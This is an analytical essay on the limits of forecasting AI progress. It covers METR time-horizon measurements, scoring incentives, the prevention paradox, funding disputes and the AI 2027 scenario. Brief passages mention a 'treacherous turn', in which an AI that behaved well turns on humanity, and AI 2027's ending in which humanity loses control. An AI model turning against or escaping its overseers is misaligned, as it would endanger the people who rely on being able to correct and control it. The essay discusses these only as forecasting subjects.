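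A question about METR's time-horizon estimates could be quick to resolve, but the answer may depend on METR's method. When METR changed its set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). A 55% increase would move a model's estimate from 2 hours to 3.1 even if the model hadn't improved, so a question with a threshold of 3 hours has to specify which version of the task set it uses.

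It may be safer to ask about the trend than about the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

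A steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up.

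Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real jobs and says performance drops substantially when people grade the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new evaluations. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

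Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the gap by comparing time horizons at 80% success inferred from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google found in their own internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert one benchmark index into another to get them, but even a ratio of 5 would matter to someone who wants to know when AI can do a month of an engineer's job. Forecasters could predict benchmark time horizons accurately and still be badly wrong about when AI will be able to do that work.

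### Regular data

The regular data series Sempere asks for would also make questions easier to write. His list includes how much computation it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, how many organizations have trained a model close in size to the largest, and how often politicians mention AI. He contrasts a researcher who surveys the field every few years with a survey that runs on a schedule and has forecasting questions about its results created automatically five years ahead.

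In 2023 Sempere credited the research institute Epoch AI with good work on this problem. It now maintains public databases of AI models, the computation used to train them, benchmark scores, chips, data centers and AI companies' finances. These cover a good part of his list, and a question writer can name one of these series in the rules instead of inventing a measure. But the leading companies often don't publish how much computation they use, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. An error in an estimate could change the answer to a question that uses the "leading lab" definition.

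Some of the most important data is not public. METR assessed how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and a forecasting question could use them, but outsiders would have to take the resolution largely on trust.

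Longer data series won't solve every problem either. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, but poorly for tasks it can't yet do. It also predicts that most of the future economic gains will come from tasks AI can't yet do, which have no trend to extend.

### Rewards that arrive too late

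Better definitions would not help with questions that resolve only after a catastrophe. The resolution comes too late to be useful, and it can also distort the forecasts people make now.

One distortion comes from the reward. Sempere's example is the question "will we get unimaginable wealth?", where forecasters have an incentive to say no, because a prize is worth less to people who are already unimaginably rich. He gives no numbers, but the Brier score makes it easy to illustrate. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p, and the reward is worth k times as much to them if the answer is yes. If they report r, the loss they should expect is

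pk(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

which is smallest at

r = pk/(pk + 1 − p)

If a forecaster believes an event has a 30% chance of happening (p = 0.3) and k = 0.1, the best report is 0.03/0.73, or about 4%, even under a scoring rule that is normally proper. For human extinction, k is 0, so the best report is 0% for anyone who isn't certain it will happen.

The reported odds are k times the real ones, but readers can't correct for this because nobody knows k and it varies from person to person. The formula describes an incentive, which forecasters may not follow. Many work for little or no pay and may simply write down what they think, in which case the scoring rule has little effect on what they report.

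### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sempere also worries about the "prevention paradox". A forecast reveals a high risk, people act on it, and the risk falls. Here is another illustration with invented numbers. Without any warning, the risk of some AI catastrophe is 40%. If forecasters announce a probability p, governments respond in proportion and the risk drops to 0.4 − 0.6p. Announcing 40% brings the risk down to 16%, so the forecast was too high. Announcing 16% leaves it at about 30%, so that forecast was too low. The only forecast that comes true is the solution of

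p = 0.4 − 0.6p

which is 25%. It is perfectly accurate, and it hides what a government most needs to know, that the risk is 40% if nobody acts.

Sometimes no forecast can match the risk that results from announcing it. For example, if governments do nothing when the announced risk is below 20%, but take measures that cut the risk to 5% when it is 20% or more, then every forecast below 20% is too low and every other forecast is too high.

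Sempere objects that the obvious fix, asking how likely a catastrophe is if nobody takes measures, produces a question that can't resolve once somebody does. Even when it can resolve, the answer may mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and a dangerous AI causes a catastrophe 60% of the time if governments do nothing. A policy of doing nothing then carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. But suppose governments can partly tell dangerous AI from safe AI, and act in 90% of the dangerous cases and 20% of the safe ones. Only one in nine of the cases where they don't act is then dangerous, so the correct conditional forecast is under 7%. A minister who read that as the risk of a policy of doing nothing would badly underestimate it.

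### Forecasting other forecasters

Another workaround is to ask what a particular group will say in a year's time about the probability of a catastrophe. The question resolves soon enough for forecasters to collect a prize while it is still worth having. If the later group is well informed and unbiased, the best prediction of its forecast is also the best current estimate of the risk. Otherwise, the question rewards people for predicting the group's mistakes. Someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects the group to say 3% should answer 3%. Sempere mentions the indirection and the operational burden, since somebody has to make sure the group still exists and answers.

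The XPT used a version called reciprocal scoring for questions too distant to resolve. It rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts, so scoring didn't require waiting for the outcome. The hope is that people who can't coordinate will do best by working out what careful people would conclude from the evidence, which usually means examining it carefully themselves. Unlike the Brier score, this gives them a reason to put effort into such questions.

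Reciprocal scoring rewards participants for predicting other people's forecasts, so they have no incentive to be right when the others are wrong. It has the same weakness as a newspaper contest described by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. A participant who thought extinction from AI had a 10% chance, but knew that most superforecasters put it below 1%, would win by predicting a figure below 1%. If the superforecasters habitually expected too little change, the scoring would reward everyone who anticipated that habit. The method is a reasonable way to get people to think about each other's arguments, but a good score is not evidence about the risk.

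Short-term proxies at least resolve based on actual events rather than opinion, but the problem is that the most and least worried XPT participants mostly agreed about them.

### The bets that nobody made

Sempere sees the same difficulty in conversations that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in late 2021, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argued about how AI would develop. These arguments didn't lead to "a string of $100k bets". He takes this to mean that some views about AI are unfalsifiable until a "treacherous turn", when an AI that has behaved well turns on humanity, and that people who hold them have no short-term views strong enough to bet on. He calls this disappointing and doubts that forecasting can do more than point it out.

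He is a little too harsh. Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano did find that they disagreed about whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16% and Christiano 8%. AI did reach that level in time, so someone who started at 50% on each of their views should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky's. This is evidence about how fast AI improves, not about whether it will kill anyone.

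People can also reasonably decline to bet on a catastrophe if they couldn't collect their winnings afterward. The economist Bryan Caplan got around this in 2017 by paying Yudkowsky $100 in advance. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. But this is also a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so someone who needed cash might accept it without expecting the world to end. At $100,000, the lender would also have to worry about not being repaid even if the world survived.

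## Whether forecasts inform decisions, and how they compare with scenarios and other methods

Sempere worries that AI forecasts nobody commissioned for a particular decision may make no difference to what anyone does, even if the questions are clearly defined and resolve on time.

The essay drew little direct response apart from Aldred's remarks about when to defer to the crowd. It is not among the posts on Sempere's Effective Altruism Forum profile, and much of the later argument about the value of forecasting took place there. That argument started independently of the essay but covers many of the same points.

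### Forecasts without a decision

Sempere gives an example of a useful forecast for somebody thinking of founding a startup. They could look at how often startups succeed, how their friends' startups have done, and how often they themselves succeed at things. They could also break the path to success into steps and estimate each one. They could then compare what the startup might earn them with staying employed.

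Suppose the job pays $150,000 a year, and the startup would pay $50,000 a year for four years, plus $4 million if it succeeds. Ignoring taxes and attitudes to risk, the startup is the better choice if it has more than a 10% chance of success. Someone who believes 8% will stay in the job. If further research is equally likely to move their estimate to 4% or 12%, then half the time they will find that leaving is worth $80,000 more than staying, so the research is worth $40,000 on average. If it can only move the estimate to 7% or 9%, it is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

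The questions Sempere quotes from the Metaculus tournament are harder to connect to a decision. They ask how many papers on natural language processing will appear on the preprint site arXiv from January 2021 to January 2030, what share of US GDP will come from software and information services at the end of 2030, and how much performance per dollar graphics chips will offer. The chip question might matter to someone planning a data center, but it is hard to think of anyone who would act differently if there were 20% more papers.

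Sempere suggests asking instead whether particular safety research agendas will succeed, whether a funder will renew its grants to safety organizations, or how Open Philanthropy will later judge its own grants. He concedes that these might be worse forecasting questions, because "success" is hard to define for a research agenda and a forecast about renewals could influence the funder.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has since used similar terms in its *Request for Proposals* on AI and forecasting, which asks for "action-guiding" forecasts. Most people wouldn't know what to do differently if a candidate's chance of winning an election rose from 45% to 60%. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more useful to a government choosing the tax. But such a forecast can be scored only if the government adopts that tax, so if forecasters consider ten possible rates,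 at least nine of their forecasts will never be scored.

Lifland's earlier *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* argues that for crowd forecasting to have an impact, people must write questions that bear on important decisions, the forecasts must be accurate and trustworthy enough, and decision-makers must be willing to use them. He doubted that the last step was the main obstacle within effective altruism, because he had seen interested decision-makers fail to get useful forecasts. He put more blame on a shortage of important questions and on weak incentives to spend time on them and collaborate. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* compares forecasting to a precise laser that someone still has to point.

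Outside that movement, willingness to act on forecasts may matter more than the quality of the questions. One participant in the 2026 debate described companies that ignored very accurate forecasts of demand and budget overruns because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

Forecasting can also be useful before there is any decision to make. In a November 2022 comment on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, Sempere defended it as a way to improve his models of the world, with probabilities as a tool to "cull inaccurate models". For example, if a model of AI progress gives at least a 90% chance to each of five independent events, the chance under that model that three or more fail to happen is below 1%. If three do fail, the model probably needs replacing. This is a good reason for a researcher to make forecasts, but a weaker one for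 a funder to pay for a public platform.

### Little time, little pay and few reasons to share

Part of Sempere's complaint about forecasting as a genre concerns effort, and he blames Metaculus's scoring rule for encouraging people to forecast on many questions. For example, if one hour of research improves a forecaster's expected Brier score on a question by 0.03 and ten hours improve it by 0.10, a forecaster with ten hours gains 0.30 in total by spending an hour on each of ten questions, but only 0.10 by spending all ten hours on one. The scoring rule therefore rewards covering all ten, even if one question matters far more than the other nine and deserves the full ten hours.

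Low pay and turnover make this worse. Platforms lose staff as well as forecasters, and projects tend to end when the person behind them leaves. A later example is the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), where Sempere worked when he wrote his 2021 paper with Lawsen. According to a comment on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, it has no staff, and two funders interested in this kind of work closed their programs fairly quickly.

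Sempere and Lawsen's paper is more specific about incentives, dividing the problems into rewards that don't match what the platform wants and conflicts of interest between platforms and forecasters. In a contest with a prize for first place, a forecaster might keep useful information private to improve their chance of winning.

Suppose Ann and Ben are competing for $1,000 on a single question, and both believe 50%. Ann finds a document that raises the probability to 90%. If she keeps it to herself, she wins whenever the event happens, so she can expect $900. If she shows it to Ben, they both report 90%, tie, and expect $500 each. Keeping quiet is worth $400 to her, but it leaves the crowd's average at 70% instead of 90% and worsens its expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13.

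The problem comes from ranking Ann and Ben. The Brier score alone doesn't cause it, because Ben's score has no effect on Ann's. Sempere suggests putting forecasters into teams or using scoring rules that cost more money but reward collaboration. If the $1,000 depended on Ann and Ben's joint accuracy, Ann would want to share the document. Teams would still have a reason to hide information from each other, but teammates would share it among themselves.

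### The dispute over funding

In early 2026, Coefficient Giving was planning to spend $8 million to $10 million on proposals for AI forecasting and reasoning tools. On 25 February it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer of these proposals. The fund became inactive on 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other programs, including one on transformative AI.

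Soon afterward, a trader who had once ranked first on Manifold called for effective altruists to stop funding forecasting, on which the trader estimated they had spent nearly $100 million. The trader credited other causes with getting hens out of cages and saving lives from malaria, but could find no case where forecasting had demonstrably improved an important decision. The trader thought the field had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it, and argued that if forecasts were so useful, more of the money should have gone to teams working on important questions instead of to platforms. The trader also suspected that forecasting survives because it is fun and feels productive.

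A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy grantmaking program* had already raised this doubt. The commenter found the publicly visible impact per dollar of Metaculus and INFER underwhelming, and was skeptical that their private influence made up the difference.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the influence is private. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and had advised senior US national security officials, but he couldn't share the details. Major reports for policymakers also cite its work. He compared the institute to think tanks and to data publishers such as Epoch AI, whose benefits are also hard to trace. He argued that a small part of the billions going into AI policy is worth spending on finding out whose views to trust.

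Sempere's most checkable example of forecasts affecting a decision is a grant program. XPT participants expected AI scores on most existing benchmarks to be close to the maximum within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did not explain why people disagreed about AI's impact. These two findings partly inspired Open Philanthropy to request proposals for better benchmarks, and its public announcement cites the XPT. Nobody has shown how much the forecasts improved the resulting grants.

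The defense did not satisfy critics. The trader pointed out that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it, and asked for an estimate of how much money the institute's advice had moved and how much more likely it had made each change. Another reader thought the XPT's low estimate of extinction risk was so wrong that advice based on it could have made companies' policies worse. A third noted that the defense relied mostly on AI work, and argued that forecasting should therefore have to compete with everything else that AI safety funders could support. The chief executive largely accepted this point, since most of the institute's funding goes to AI work, and added that the institute's funders had seen the confidential cases.

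By a rough calculation, spending $100 million on forecasting pays for itself if it makes $10 billion of other spending 1% more effective. Governments and foundations that take some interest in forecasts spend far more than $10 billion, but the dispute is hard to settle because nobody has measured how much of that money is influenced by forecasts or how much more effective forecasts make it. One researcher in the discussion knew of no randomized trials but was working on one.

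The trader is right that there is little public evidence given the money spent. This complaint is strongest against public platforms, as is Sempere's point about decisions. It is weaker against research commissioned by a client, though even there the chief executive lists fitting forecasts to decision-makers' needs among the unsolved problems.

### Whether AI forecasters remove the cost

AI systems could ease several of these problems, which come from forecasters being expensive, busy or bored. A question costs $2,500 if ten people each spend five hours on it at $50 an hour, so 200 questions cost $500,000. The institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper, which would bring the total below $5,000. A government could then ask about dozens of versions of a policy. It could also give the system confidential documents that it would never post on a public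 website.

The AI systems also have to be accurate. Coefficient Giving expected them to match or beat top superforecasters soon. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which brings together 11 Metaculus analyses, reports that the site's best human forecasters beat the AI systems by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments. In May 2026 they were still ahead of every individual system, though the systems were improving. The trend on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, suggested in 2026 that AI would catch up with top human forecasters in roughly a year. AI has improved a lot since May, so the gap may already be smaller.

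Metaculus used questions whose answers nobody knew yet, which is slow but fair. Many other tests ask a model to "predict" events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) objects to these tests, especially because information about the answer can leak into them. For example, a search tool may return an article edited after the event. The choice of question can also be a clue. If a researcher writes questions from later news stories, a question about whether an obscure minister will resign suggests that the minister did something newsworthy.

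Accuracy on such tests is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2050, for the same reasons that short-range skill is weak evidence of it in people. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests, more hopefully, that a genius who really understood AI and economics might have almost no uncertainty left about whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, whereas a sports result always depends partly on chance. That seems too optimistic, since a war or a change in the law could delay automation by years, and today's systems lack that level of understanding in any case.

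Cheap forecasts would help most with the problems of effort and pay, and less with choosing questions, although Coefficient Giving hoped that AI could also break a vague question such as "what will be the overall effect of this policy?" into parts that forecasters can answer. People would still have to be willing to act on the forecasts, and Coefficient Giving notes that a record of accuracy often doesn't convince them without an explanation.

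### Scenarios and other methods

Sempere warns that even for readers who accept all these criticisms of forecasting, scenario planning could be worse. Scenario planning means describing possible futures in concrete detail and using them to prepare. Its practitioners may assume even more strongly than forecasters that they know roughly how events will unfold, and may have no way to notice when all their hypotheses are bad.

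AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Lifland, Alexander and others, is a useful test. It describes how AI companies might automate their own research, and humanity loses control in one of its two endings. By June 2027 in the story, most people at the leading company can no longer contribute much. In the worse ending, a robot economy has spread over large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

Sempere's first worry applies here. A story has to follow one sequence of events, and long sequences are unlikely. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the previous one, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. The authors know this, and when the trader offered to bet that robots would occupy less than 20% of the ocean by the end of 2032, one of them put the chance of the robots reaching 20% at only about a third. Readers who remember the story and not the probabilities will think it more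 likely than its authors do.

AI 2027 also uses numerical models to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers. One version extends METR's time-horizon trend but makes each doubling 10% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes 4 months, ten doublings take 26 months, and infinitely many take 40. A critic might object that the task requires a time horizon a thousand times longer than the model assumes, which means ten more doublings after the first ten. That should be a serious objection, but it would delay the result by only 9 months, compared with 40 months if every doubling took 4 months.

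The date therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, and better data on current systems would change it surprisingly little. One commenter argued more generally that forecasters should test such basic assumptions instead of refining the ranges of the inputs. Another critic objected that the authors had used their own judgment to estimate when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of AI research tasks, instead of using the curve they had fitted to the data. An author replied that intuitive adjustments to a model are reasonable, and that the model was the "least bad" one available. That is a fair reason to use the model, though its dates could still be off by more than a year or two.

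Sempere's second worry applies less to AI 2027. Because the scenario has dates, people can check it, and they have been arguing about how well it matches events. Its authors were right to expect fast progress when most forecasters expected less. If people at the leading companies are still doing much of the research in late 2027, that will count against the scenario, whereas a vaguer one could not be tested this way. One author thinks such work is valuable mainly for the new ways of thinking about the problem it offers, more than for its numbers, and a list of forecasting questions seldom offers new ways of thinking.

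Planners can also write several scenarios and look for a policy that works tolerably in all of them, so they don't need to know which one is right. This helps only if the scenarios differ in the assumptions that matter, not just in how the same story ends.

Sempere thinks deferring to pundits may have even worse downsides than forecasting. He quotes the blogger Dan Luu, who reviewed futurists' old predictions and found that people who applied a few big ideas to everything did badly, even when the ideas were right. The more accurate ones knew their subject deeply and tended to learn from their mistakes. Sempere concedes that a brilliant theorist such as Eric Drexler, on a good day, would beat forecasting. But it is hard to know in advance which theorist is having a good day without a record of their predictions.

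Sempere has since become friendlier to scenarios. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) asks what 2040 will be "at least as wacky as". His minimum assumes only that current technologies spread, so that language models automate much intellectual work and household robots become common. He finds setting this minimum easier than guessing the year AGI will arrive, and already useful for planning. This approach avoids the problem of a long sequence of steps, because the minimum still holds if the world turns out much stranger. He also praises a new AI tool for scenario planning.

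### Building forecasts around decisions

Sempere describes Strategy C, paying someone to build a better kind of forecasting, in only a few lines. He says the funder should state explicitly which decisions need better foresight. He also observes that forecasters have often done more meaningful work by studying a topic in depth and writing a report with predictions than by giving predictions alone.

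In practice, this might mean asking the decision-maker to name a break-even probability, like the 10% in the startup example, before any forecasting starts. If all the forecasts are well to one side of it, the remaining disagreement doesn't matter and the work can stop. If they fall on both sides, the funder knows where more research is worth paying for. Critics can also check afterward whether the decision-maker did what they said they would.

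Sempere still considers the weak connection between forecasts and decisions one of forecasting's biggest problems. In the 2026 newsletter, he contrasts prediction markets, which can turn into casinos, with shares in a company. Someone who buys shares in a new company is forecasting its success and helping to fund it, so the forecast and the decision are the same act. He has an interest in the subject, as a grant related to the newsletter was not going to be renewed. The comparison doesn't carry over to catastrophes, because there are no shares to buy in a pandemic that was prevented.

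His own later work is closer to strategy C. He runs Sentinel, a team that tries to anticipate and respond to large-scale risks. It publishes weekly minutes and has covered a new variant of bird flu, US tariffs and the ceasefire between India and Pakistan. It also searches Reddit and Twitter posts for early signs of trouble. Its forecasts are frequent and mostly short-range, so the team can learn from its mistakes, and it pairs forecasting with a plan for acting on what it finds. But the minutes go to general readers, who may face different decisions or none.
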